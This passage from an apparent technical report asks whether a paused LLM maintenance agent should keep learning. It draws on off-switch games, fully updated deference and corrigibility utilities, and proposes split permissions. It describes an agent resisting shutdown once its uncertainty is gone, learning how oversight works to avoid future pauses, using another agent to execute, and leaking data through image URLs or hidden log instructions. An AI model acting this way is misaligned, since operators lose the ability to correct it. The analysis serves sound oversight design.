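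These 2021 results concern game-playing networks trained for far longer than any plausible pause. Sixty readings in an hour would not ruin a network this way. Ostrovski and colleagues also note that earlier work had trained networks successfully on recorded data. They suggest that dataset size explains the difference, since the earlier datasets covered a full run of 200 million steps instead of the latest million. The risk is greatest when an agent trains for a long time on a narrow record of what others did.

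### Learning how to experiment from recordings

Two years later, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) got a much more encouraging result in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* by changing what the agent had to learn. Their agents only needed to learn how to discover causes and effects once they could act, without knowing them in advance.

The task had five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed in every episode. The agent had five steps to set variables and watch the others respond. It then had to make the value of one named variable as high as possible. The agent trained by imitating recordings of an expert who set each variable in turn, worked out the connections and chose the best intervention.

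In the training recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the tests, D was E's strongest influence or lay on the path from it. The agents experimented, detected the new link and earned close to the maximum reward, whereas an agent that had only memorised which variables affect which would have ignored D. Their choices matched the optimal ones significantly more often than they matched four simpler strategies, such as repeating whatever had given the highest value so far or relying on correlations. The results held across five training runs per condition.

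In a second experiment, only five of the ten variables mattered in each episode, and the agents were told which five. After training on some sets of five, the agents experimented correctly on sets they had never seen, testing each relevant variable once and leaving the others alone.

This is consistent with the prize-or-frog problem, because the expert in these recordings had no secret knowledge to act on. She tested the variables in order from a random starting point, so the learner could infer nothing about the connections from her choice of experiments, and she based her final choice on results that the learner also saw. The learner does not act, but the recordings still contain the expert's interventions. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to reading a scientific paper, whose data are experimental even though the reader did none of the experiments.

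The maintenance agent would learn most from watching an engineer throttle for two minutes, lift the limit to see whether the errors return, and then throttle again. It could use this procedure in a later incident with a different cause. It would have no procedure to copy if it only ever saw her apply the right fix immediately.

Lampinen and colleagues also gave the task to a language model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, without further training. In a text version of a game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the model had to experiment to find out which property earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the properties ever earned the reward. The model could then solve episodes where the third property did, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning. This result also supports writing the engineer's reasons into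 the log.

The tasks were small and tidy, the imitating agents always had new recordings to learn from, and the language model's result comes from three prompts per condition. Lampinen and colleagues say they don't consider passive learning as good as active learning. In follow-up tests, agents facing a new network needed to be able to intervene, because observing it wasn't enough. A paused agent can learn how to run a test, but it won't know the answer for this database until somebody runs one.

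### Language-model agents and others' data

Researchers now ask the same question about training language models. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, divides the methods by whether a model trains on outputs it has just generated or on material from elsewhere, such as expert demonstrations. Material from elsewhere can show a model behaviour it wouldn't yet produce reliably, while training on its own outputs improves it in the situations it actually encounters.

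That difference is large for agents that work through many steps. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied agents that repair software, comparing a smaller "student" model with the stronger "expert" it had learned to imitate. They found that the two models' histories grew further apart during a task, and that the student kept reaching situations the expert's recordings didn't cover.

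Their remedy closely resembles a pause in which an engineer takes over. The student starts a task, and at a random point within the first 30 turns the expert takes control and finishes it. The student then trains on what the expert did from there, and only on tasks where the repair passed its tests. For a student with 32 billion parameters, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, was as follows:

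| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% |
| 3,000 recordings of the expert alone | 36.0% |
| 2,000 recordings of the expert alone and 961 takeovers | 40.0% |
| The same mixture, also training on the student's own turns before the takeover | 31.8% |

The bottom row is the best evidence here for marking who took each action. When the training treated the student's moves as examples to imitate, nearly all the benefit disappeared, even though all those tasks had succeeded. For a 7-billion-parameter student, treating the moves this way made no difference. If the maintenance agent's logs later become training data, the turns before the engineer stepped in should probably be kept as context, but not as examples to imitate.

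The experiment also shows that an agent's own data is not always better. The 32-billion-parameter student's performance fell sharply when it trained only on complete recordings of itself, even though Lauffer and colleagues had removed the failures and the obvious loops. The student was imitating its own old successes, which is different from trying something and finding out what happens.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, tested how much a model gains from seeing the results of actions the expert didn't take. At each step of an expert's recording, they let the model propose other actions, executed them and recorded the results. In one version, the model learned to predict those results. In the other, it wrote explanations of why the expert's action had led to a better outcome, and trained on them. Both versions beat plain imitation for all three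 models in all eight environments, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. On WebShop, a simulated online store, training on an eighth of the expert recordings plus these trials gave better results than imitating all the recordings.

They also tried methods that used the same kind of material without the results, which is what a paused agent's record would contain. These are the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation:

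| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| With the model's explanations of the expert's actions, but no results | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| Preferring the expert's action to the model's proposal | 53.1% | 82.8% |
| Predicting the results of executed proposals | 58.6% | 85.9% |

The preference method needs only pairs of actions, which a shadow-mode log contains, such as the restart an agent proposed and the throttling the engineer chose instead. The method improved on imitation, but training collapsed within tens of steps, and the scores shown are the best from before the collapse. Training on explanations without results made performance worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to invented facts. An agent that spent its pause writing reasons for the engineer's decisions, and later trained on those reasons, might have the same problem.

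So proposals have some value when they aren't executed, but considerably less than when they are. Work on both approaches continues. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) trains agents from expert recordings without executing anything during training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes methods that mix a stronger model's demonstrations with the learner's own attempts.

### What training on others' data can erase

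Training that improves a model at one task can damage it at others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured how forgetting depends on the source of the training data. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time, either by imitating correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model or by reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. They tested each model on the other tasks, including two sets of safety tests.

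| Target task, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Imitation: gain on the task | Imitation: loss elsewhere | Own answers: gain on the task | Own answers: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss means a slight improvement. Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in several ways, so Chen and colleagues removed the differences one at a time. Forgetting generally stayed low as long as the current version of the model generated the answers.

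The model still forgot a great deal when it imitated correct answers it had generated before training began, but it forgot little or nothing when it generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The forked tandem showed a similar pattern with a different kind of network. In both cases, the learner needed data generated by a recent version of itself.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation in which authorship matters only indirectly. They measure how far training has moved a model from its original behaviour on the new task. With $\pi_0$ for the original model, $\pi$ for the trained one and $x$ for an input from the new task, the distance is

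$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\Bigr]$$

This number accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. A model that learns from its own answers can only strengthen things it was already fairly likely to say, so it tends to stay close to where it started.

Shenfeld and colleagues' best evidence is a case where training on outside data caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. Many sets of labels were therefore correct, and they calculated the set closest to what the network already tended to answer and trained on that. Chen and colleagues report that the link between this distance and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments, so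 it is better to treat distance as a good predictor of forgetting than as a law.

If the distance account is roughly right, training the maintenance agent on the engineer's decisions would be harmless mainly where the agent would have made the same decision anyway. The agent would learn the most from the cases where they disagreed, but those cases would also move it furthest from its earlier behaviour. None of the experiments described here tested this on a paused agent's records, and all of them used models that are small by current standards.

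### What applies to notes and what applies to weights

Much of this evidence doesn't apply to most paused LLM agents, because they will change only their context or memory. An agent with frozen weights can't lose skill the way the forked tandem did, and it can't suffer catastrophic forgetting. A misleading note can make it behave worse but leaves its underlying abilities intact.

Confounding applies even when the agent's weights are not being updated. The lever-pulling agent had no weights to train and went wrong only by treating its own actions as evidence. A maintenance agent that reads an unmarked log can make the same mistake within one session. The three marks are therefore needed from the first log entry the agent reads, whatever an operator decides about weight updates.

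The encouraging result also applies to learning from examples in context, since Chinchilla learned a strategy for experimenting from four of them. It is less clear how much it matters, for a model with frozen weights, whether the examples are its own. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) studies both learning from play and learning from supplied examples, but it uses competitive games for play and mathematics problems for supplied examples, so a difference between them could come from the task. The software-repair results suggest keeping an agent's own turns separate from the expert's, but they concern training. Labeling the agent's turns in the context might work better or worse than leaving them out of training.

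An agent's notes can also be used to update its weights later. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a system that extracts lessons from recorded interactions and then trains them into the model. During training, the model writes new responses to the recorded situations without access to the original environment. These responses may reduce forgetting, but they can't correct a lesson that was wrong when the system extracted it.

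## Whether an agent should learn during a pause

Even if the maintenance agent can draw the right conclusions from what it observes, the operator may not want it to. The case for letting it learn rests on three premises: free information never leaves a rational decision-maker worse off on average, an agent with current beliefs makes fewer mistakes when it returns, and a pause teaches the agent something about what people want. Each premise holds up fairly well if the agent's goals match its overseers' but can fail otherwise.

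### The value of free information

The mathematician I. J. Good published a proof of the first premise in 1967, but the idea is older. Frank Ramsey left a similar proof in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931 (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

Suppose an agent can choose among actions $A_j$ now, or first make a free observation with possible results $E_k$ and then choose. Let $EU(A_j\mid E_k)$ be the expected utility of action $A_j$ once the agent has seen result $E_k$. Then

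$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j EU(A_j\mid E_k)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(A_j\mid E_k)$$

The left side is the agent's expected utility if it looks first and picks the best action for each result, and the right side is its expected utility if it chooses one action now, before knowing the result. Looking can't lower expected utility, because the agent can still take the same action whatever it sees. Looking raises it if some result would lead the agent to a better action.

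The connection count from the server incident is an example. As before, half the incidents are overloads, and throttling clears 90% of overloads but only 50% of all incidents. Suppose a restart clears 20% of overloads and 70% of faults, or 45% of all incidents. An agent that can't see the count should therefore throttle. An agent that can see it throttles in an overload and restarts in a fault, and succeeds in $\tfrac12\cdot0.9+\tfrac12\cdot0.7=80\%$ of incidents.

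The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and then maximises expected utility. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence, which would cover a noisy sensor. But the act of looking must not change how well the actions work, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz) shows how easily it can. In one case, a reliable predictor has guessed whether a person will look out of the window. If she guessed yes, she put $1 in a black box, and if she guessed no, she put $2 in a white one. The person thinks both guesses equally likely. Without looking, he takes the white box and expects $1. Looking would convince him that she had foreseen it, so he would take the black box, which he values at only $0.50 before looking. A paused agent could face a similar choice if people prepared for its return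 differently depending on what they expected it to have read.

### Where the premises fail

The theorem scores every outcome by the agent's own goals. Suppose the maintenance agent cares only about clearing incidents, while the operator values a cleared incident at 10 points and loses 12 points whenever a restart cuts off her customers. Before the agent can see the connection count, it always throttles, and she gets $0.5\cdot10=5$ points per incident on average. Once it can see the count, it restarts the database whenever there is a fault, and she gets

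$$\tfrac12\,(0.9\cdot10)+\tfrac12\,(0.7\cdot10-12)=2$$

The agent's success rate has risen from 50% to 80%, and the operator is worse off.

The theorem also relies on the agent's own probabilities. An agent that trusts a log will expect to gain from reading it, even if an attacker has rewritten it. That expectation is correct given the agent's beliefs, but reading the log can still lead to disaster.

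The second premise clearly holds for facts about the world. An agent that knows the error rate is 1% won't restart a database to fix an error rate of 8%. But better facts don't correct a bad goal, and they can make an agent more effective at pursuing one. The premise also gives only limited support for learning *during* the pause, since a short briefing at the end would prevent many of the same mistakes.

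Whether the correction itself teaches the right lesson depends on how the agent regards its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) distinguishes an agent that is uncertain about its goal and correctly treats people as the source of it from an agent that regards its goal as settled. The uncertain agent takes a pause as evidence that the restart was a bad idea. The agent with a settled goal treats the pause as outside interference and has no reason to revise the goal, though it can still learn which proposals get it paused. Both agents might then stop proposing restarts while customers are connected, so the operator couldn't tell from that change alone which lesson her agent had learned.

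### What the operator risks

An agent that keeps learning during a pause will have changed since people inspected it. A reviewer might spend an hour-long pause reading the agent's context and notes and conclude that it is fit to resume. By then the agent has taken in sixty readings and a change log, and perhaps rewritten its notes, so she has approved a state that no longer exists. She can reduce this problem by inspecting a frozen copy and then reading only what the live agent has added to its context and notes since the copy was made.

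The agent may also keep receiving corrupted input during the pause. If the operator paused it because a log contained a hidden instruction, letting it keep reading that log gives the attacker more chances to get something into its notes.

During a pause, the agent also sees how its oversight works. It might learn how long the operator takes to respond at night, which wordings of a request she approves, and whether anyone checks the change log. A well-intentioned agent could use this information to send its questions when someone is awake, but an agent that wanted to avoid the next pause would find it at least as useful.

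The remaining risk is that an agent defers to people *because* it doesn't know what they want, and learning removes that reason.

### Why an uncertain agent defers

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The action has utility $U$ for the human. In the simplest version she knows $U$ and the robot doesn't, but the robot wants whatever is best for her. If it waits, she allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Acting is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and switching off is worth 0. Therefore

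$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

This is Good's inequality with the human's decision as the free observation. The robot waits because her answer contains information that it lacks.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the model covers any decision an agent could leave to a human, so it also applies to a restart that needs approval. Suppose the restart is worth 4 to the operator if she would approve it and −6 if she wouldn't:

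| Agent's probability that she would approve | Value of its best choice without her | Value of waiting for her | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 (do nothing) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 (restart) | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 3.5 (restart) | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| 1.00 | 4.0 (restart) | 4.0 | 0 |

If an agent uses its pause to learn what she approves of, it moves down this table. At 0.95, it still prefers to wait only if the loss from waiting is less than 0.3. If customers see errors while she decides, it may prefer to restart the database without waiting for her.

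*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human with limited rationality and finds that uncertainty is still necessary for the agent to leave the off switch alone. But uncertainty may not be sufficient. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an agent might not value learning, or might doubt that the human's response would reveal her actual preferences. Either would weaken its reason to wait.

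### Fully updated deference

Arbital's online article *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into an objection to the whole approach. In its example, an AI gives equal probability to three accounts of what it should maximise, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$. No single outcome is good under all three. The AI believes that people know which is right, or at least act as if they do. It starts to pursue $U_1$, sees its programmers walk towards the off switch and concludes that $U_1$ was wrong. That leaves $U_2$ and $U_3$ at 50% each.

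The AI could aim for a compromise between them, or let people switch it off and pursue the right goal themselves. Suppose a compromise scores 4 under either account, while people left to themselves would score 7. The AI should accept shutdown, even though it could score 10 if it knew the right goal. The article then adds a third option, in which the AI avoids shutdown, studies people until the uncertainty is gone, and then maximises the right goal for a score of 10. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown now, before it has learned more.

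The obvious fix, making the AI believe that it can't learn which goal is right by watching people, also removes its reason to defer to them, because it would no longer treat their decision to switch it off as evidence about the goal. Arbital adds that an AI that can't resolve its remaining uncertainty will maximise the average of its hypotheses as if that average were a fixed goal.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) contains a short public exchange about the objection. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped write the original off-switch paper, observes that the extra option amounts to "do nothing, keep observing", and asks what the problem is if that is guaranteed to be harmless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers that the AI can foresee when more evidence will no longer be worth collecting, and will defend itself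 in advance so that it can act then.

If the execution gate holds, a pause with continued observation is very close to Russell's harmless case. The agent gets the evidence without having to resist anyone, and it can't defend itself while its effects are blocked. Yudkowsky's concern then applies to the end of the pause, when the gate opens and the agent may no longer see much reason to ask.

Whether that is bad depends on whether the agent has learned the truth. If its hypotheses include what people really want and it weighs the evidence well, but it still concludes that a shutdown would be a mistake, it is probably right by people's own standards. The example therefore needs a second fault, such as initial hypotheses that leave out the truth. Russell similarly argues that the objection assumes an absurd prior, in which people certainly want paperclips and only the colour is in doubt. He adds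 that a goal only 0.1% worse than the true one would probably still serve people much better than their own unaided efforts.

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can come so close. He expects every learning rule that people currently know how to write to settle on something far from human values. An off switch is most valuable when its designers have made that kind of mistake, so uncertainty can't serve as a backup for the learning rule if it produces deference only when the rule is sound. This seems right to me as a criticism of uncertainty as a *permanent* safeguard. But an hour of error rates won't bring the maintenance agent close to having learned everything, and it could easily still be uncertain about the operator's wishes when the pause ends.

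Another reply accepts full updating. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences won't be indifferent between obeying a request and evading it, even if everything afterwards is the same. If the maintenance agent learned everything about what the operator wants, it would learn that she wants a paused agent to stay paused, and so it would have learned to defer. This is reassuring only if the agent cares about her preferences, which an operator who suspects it of misbehaving can't assume.

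### The File Deletion Game

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. That assumption fails when the agent has watched a server for an hour while its operator was busy. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the human and the agent each have information that the other lacks.

In their main example, a woman wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

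| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she has to judge from the version alone. On 1.0 the code is worth $(3-5)/2=-1$ on average, so she refuses. On 2.0 it is worth $(-1+5)/2=2$, so she agrees. The expected payoff is $(-1+5)/4=1$.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, and the payoff is $(3-1+5)/4=7/4$. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of policies. So even an assistant that shares her goals exactly, and works with a perfectly rational human, runs code without asking her half the time.

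If either of them learns the fact the other knows, that one can run the code in the two good cases and not in the two bad ones, for an average payoff of $(3+5)/4=2$.

| What each side knows | Best payoff | Does the assistant wait? |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the version, it knows the code, and it must always wait | 1 | Always |
| The same, but it may act alone | 7/4 | Only with modern code |
| The assistant also learns the version | 2 | It never needs to |
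| She also learns the code type | 2 | It always can |

The two bottom rows follow from a general result in the paper. If one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make every decision without any loss. The payoffs are the same in both rows, but in one the assistant no longer needs her and in the other it can leave every decision to her. For the maintenance agent, this favours a pause in which the agent informs the operator. It could spend the hour reporting what it sees in the logs instead of working out what she would say.

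The agent's report would have to be fairly complete. If an agent can pass on everything it has observed, always waiting is one of the optimal policies. But Garber and colleagues construct games with limited communication in which one additional message changes the best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

### Why withholding data can backfire

In the File Deletion Game, the operator could get the assistant to defer by keeping it ignorant. An assistant that couldn't read the code would have nothing to contribute, so it could always wait, but the payoff would drop to 1. However, Garber and colleagues prove that taking away only some of an agent's information can make it defer less.

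A small example shows how. Suppose the maintenance agent sees one of three alerts, and only the operator knows whether customers are connected. All six combinations are equally likely, and a restart is worth:

| | Alert 1 | Alert 2 | Alert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No customers connected | +5 | +1 | −1 |
| Customers connected | −5 | −1 | +5 |

(With the third alert, stuck connections have jammed the database, so a restart helps the people who are connected.)

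The best policy is to ask about alerts 1 and 2 and restart immediately on alert 3. The operator agrees whenever nobody is connected, and the payoff is $(5+1+4)/6=10/6$. If someone cuts off a data source and the agent can no longer tell alert 2 from alert 3, asking about the merged alert would get the wrong answer too often, because the operator's rule suits alerts 1 and 2. The agent then does best to stop asking about alert 2. It asks only about alert 1 and restarts immediately on the other two, and its payoff falls to $(5+4)/6=9/6$.

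Giving the human more information can also make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human can see only the first digit of the version number, and the payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, which yields 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always waiting. Extra information lets the pair better choose the cases in which to act, which may require more waiting or less.

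The model leaves out a lot that matters in a pause. The game lasts one step, so the agent has no future to protect. Asking the human carries no penalty. Both sides share one payoff, which excludes agents with different goals, the kind an operator is most likely to fear. The human is also rational enough to infer something from the agent's choice to ask her. When Garber and colleagues drop this last assumption, giving her more information can lower the payoff, and an agent could then have an incentive to keep her less informed. They leave open how often this happens in practice. The model is best read as a warning that no simple rule connects what an agent knows with how much it defers.

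### Deference that does not rest on ignorance

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* gives two separate reasons why an agent might accept shutdown: it doesn't know about the off switch, or it is uncertain about its goal. Learning can remove both reasons. An agent that defers for some other reason could keep learning without becoming less willing to be shut down. Thornley's proposal, discussed in the section on bias, tries to provide such a reason by making the agent neutral about when it is shut down, which doesn't depend on what it knows about human goals.

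A proposal from 2025 ranks deference above the task itself. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores:

$$U=\alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5$$

In order, they reward waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and doing the task. The deference score $U_1$ is +1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. The weights fall so steeply that no gain lower down can make up for a loss of deference. If the task score lies between $-B$ and $B$, one of the conditions is

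$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$$

With $B=10$ and weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1, an agent that acts without permission loses $2\cdot43=86$ points for deference. It can gain at most 85 points: 44 for truthfulness, 21 for avoiding irreversible changes and 20 for the task. It can't gain any for the off switch, because waiting already earns the top score there. The agent therefore waits regardless of what it has learned about the operator, so the odd effects of information in the File Deletion Game disappear.

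This agent gives up the extra 3/4 that an assistant could earn there by acting alone. It can more than recover this loss by telling the human which type of code it has. The truthfulness score helps by penalising false reports, although an agent can avoid making them by saying nothing.

Obedience also doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi proves that people benefit overall if they switch the agent off whenever its action looks harmful on average, and if switching it off is itself safe. A tired operator who approves everything doesn't meet the first condition. If the agent learns its five scores from data, the guarantee becomes an upper limit on the probability of failure, and this limit rises with the errors in the learned scores. Nayebi also says the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

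The extension to many steps covers only agents that discount future rewards heavily. It requires each safety margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus $B\alpha_5$. The third margin is smaller than $\alpha_4$, while $B_{\max}$ is larger than $4\alpha_4$ because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The third margin can therefore meet the requirement only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)<1$, which means $\gamma$ must be below 1/9. Such an agent gives a reward one step ahead less than a ninth of the weight of an immediate one, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that plans seriously for what it will do after a pause.

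Learning must also leave the ranking unchanged. Nayebi's agent loses points for changing its own values, but if an attacker rewrites them, no general procedure can decide whether the altered agent will *ever* misbehave, though it is feasible to check its behaviour over a limited number of steps. An operator who allowed weight updates during a pause would have a milder version of this problem, since training on new data could unintentionally shift the ranking.

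*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a related approach, in which the human sends a shutdown instruction along with her preferences. The agent should never block a shutdown she has asked for or cause one she hasn't. It would then still have to obey an order to stay paused, however well it could predict her other wishes.

### Choosing by the reason for the pause

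An operator can choose among three basic policies. With live learning, the agent reads data as it arrives and updates its context or notes. With no learning, the agent is frozen or receives no data. With buffered learning, the software records the data, people review it, and the agent learns only from what they release.

The File Deletion Game shows one advantage of buffering, which is that the information reaches people first. A reviewer who has read the buffer knows what the agent is about to learn, so the agent has less private information and more reason to leave decisions to her. She can also withhold records of how the operators handled the pause.

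It also has drawbacks, because somebody has to read the buffer. Sixty error rates take a minute to read, but an hour of raw logs could take far longer than an hour, and a tired reader can miss a hidden instruction. The reader's choices about what to keep can also distort what the agent learns, just as deleting interrupted episodes can. She should at least mark where she has removed something, so that the agent doesn't mistake a gap for a quiet period.

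The best policy depends on why the operator paused the agent. These ratings are judgements based on the arguments above:

| Reason for the pause | Live learning | Buffered learning | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine approval | Best: the facts stay current and nobody distrusts the agent | Safe, but wastes a reviewer's time | Risks an outdated action |
| Outside hazard | Usually best | Better if the hazard may distort the data | Leaves the agent unprepared for a changed situation |
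| Suspected misbehaviour | Risky: the agent changes during the inspection and can study it | Best, with a frozen agent | Safe, but the agent will need a briefing |
| Suspected corrupted input | Worst: the attack may continue | Suitable once people have found and removed the corruption | Best until then |

In a routine approval, the operator only wants to check one restart. The agent should keep reading the error rate so that it can withdraw the proposal if the database recovers. The readings also help her decide if the agent shows them to her.

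An operator might pause an agent because of an outside hazard, such as a failure at the company's cloud provider, so that it won't try to repair servers that have nothing wrong with them. She has no particular reason to distrust the agent, and it will need to know which servers came back. But the failure may also have broken the monitoring system. If that system reports an error rate of 0% because no requests are getting through, an agent that keeps observing during the pause could wrongly record that the incident is over.

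If the operator suspects misbehaviour, she needs the agent to stay unchanged while she inspects it. She should save its state at once, hide investigators' messages from it, and let incoming data collect in a buffer. The premise that corrections are instructive is weakest here, because she doubts that the agent would learn the right lesson. She may want to tell it why she paused it, but she can do that after the inspection.

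Freezing the agent may not be enough when its input has been corrupted, because the hostile text could already be in its context or notes. The operator has to find out when the corruption began and restore the agent to a state from before then. The buffer is still worth keeping as evidence for the people tracing the attack, even if the agent never reads it.

These recommendations concern learning through context and notes. Updating the agent's weights is a poor idea whichever of the four reasons led to the pause, because passive learners quickly lost skill in the forked tandem experiment and because it is hard to inspect what training has changed.

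Often the operator has only a few seconds to react to an alarming proposal and doesn't yet know the reason for the pause. Buffering new data is then the safest default, because she can release it to the agent as soon as the alarm turns out to be false. If she starts with live learning and the alarm is real, she can recover the earlier agent only if someone saved its state before it read anything more.

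## Separating permission to observe from permission to execute

Most computer systems control access with read and write permissions, which are too coarse for pausing an agent while it continues observing. With read permission, the maintenance agent can receive the error rate every minute, but it can also run heavy searches on a database that is already overloaded. Without write permission, it can't restart anything, but it also can't take notes or warn the operator about a new fault.

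Microsoft's guidance for companies that deploy agents describes how a "Reader" role can lead to an agent having too much access. A team gives its agent broad read access because the first job only involves looking. When the team later wants the agent to fix what it finds, the team grants more access than the repairs need instead of rethinking the role.

The term "write" is also imprecise. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a sandbox, a restricted area in which an operating system confines a program. The sandbox blocked writing files outside the agent's working folder but allowed deletion on a second drive, where one test command silently removed a decoy file. Jing had assumed that a sandbox that blocked writing would also block deletion.

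Some designers classify operations by whether they are reversible. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that classifies reading the agent's own files as harmless. It classifies fetching a web page as irreversible, along with some commands that only read the state of a server cluster.

### Eight permissions

The six processes from the start of this report are too coarse for setting a paused agent's permissions. This section splits planning into predicting and proposing, and makes reporting to people a separate permission. The table gives settings for the server incident, assuming the operator has no reason to distrust the agent or its data.

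| Permission | Example | Setting during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Receive data | The monitoring system sends the error rate | On, from a fixed list of sources |
| Query | The agent searches last week's logs | Only on a separate copy of the logs |
| Predict | The agent estimates how fast errors will fall | On |
| Report to people | The agent warns that a disk is filling up | On, in plain text, to named people |
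| Write memory | The agent notes that throttling cleared the overload | Only in a draft file |
| Update weights | A training job learns from the incident | Off |
| Propose actions | The agent suggests adding a server | On, in a log that no software executes |
| Execute | The agent restarts the database | Off |

The paused agent keeps receiving data so that it doesn't resume with an outdated 8% error rate in its context. The list of sources is fixed because each source could carry a hidden instruction. A number is almost always too short to contain one, but a log line may include whatever a customer typed into a form.

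Predicting has no direct effect outside the agent, and a language model can't process a new reading without making some predictions. The risk comes from what people or software do with those predictions.

*Reporting* is valuable because people are doing the repairs and can make better decisions when the agent shares what it knows. The reports should go to people, not to other agents. If the paused agent asked a deployment agent to restart the database and it did, the pause would have failed. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with more privileges misuses them on behalf of one with fewer. The reports should also be in plain text because some chat windows load images automatically. If a report included an image whose web address contained a customer's details, displaying the report would send those details to the server hosting the image.

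*Memory* persists after the pause, so the agent writes its notes in a draft file that a person checks before the agent can use them later. This is a small form of buffered learning. *Weight updates* stay off because passive training can damage a model's abilities and the result is hard to inspect.

*Proposals* let the operator see whether the agent has given up on the restart. The log of proposals has to be separate from any queue of pending commands. The operator could still paste a proposed command into a terminal herself, and Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that their harness cannot control text a person copies from an agent.

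*Execution* is off, and the execution gate enforces that. The query setting needs a longer explanation because people often mistake queries for observation.

### A query is an action

Passive observation sends nothing out, but a query does, and it can do harm in at least four ways.

A request to read data can change the system that receives it. If customers are using every connection the database has, a log search on the same database takes a connection from one of them. Some web links also confirm an order or cancel a subscription as soon as anyone opens them.

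Observing can cost money. If a log service charges $5 per terabyte searched and the agent searches two terabytes every minute, an hour of observing costs $600.

What an agent looks up can reveal intentions. Anyone who sees it search for how to repair a particular security flaw can guess that the company's servers still have that flaw.

Searching the web or opening a page can also send data out. A search term or web address can contain a password, and the site's owner receives the password even if the page doesn't exist.

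Eisenach and colleagues show how to put a limit on this last harm by splitting a task between two agents. A private agent reads the company's source code but has no network access. It sends a question to a researcher, an agent that can search the web but can't read anything private. Let $S$ be the private data, $M$ everything the private agent sends the researcher, $E$ everything the researcher sends out, and $Z$ the public information. If the researcher learns about $S$ only through $M$, and $M$ always has a length of $k$ bytes, then

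$$I(S;E\mid Z)\;\le\;I(S;M\mid Z)\;\le\;H(M\mid Z)\;\le\;8k\ \text{bits}$$

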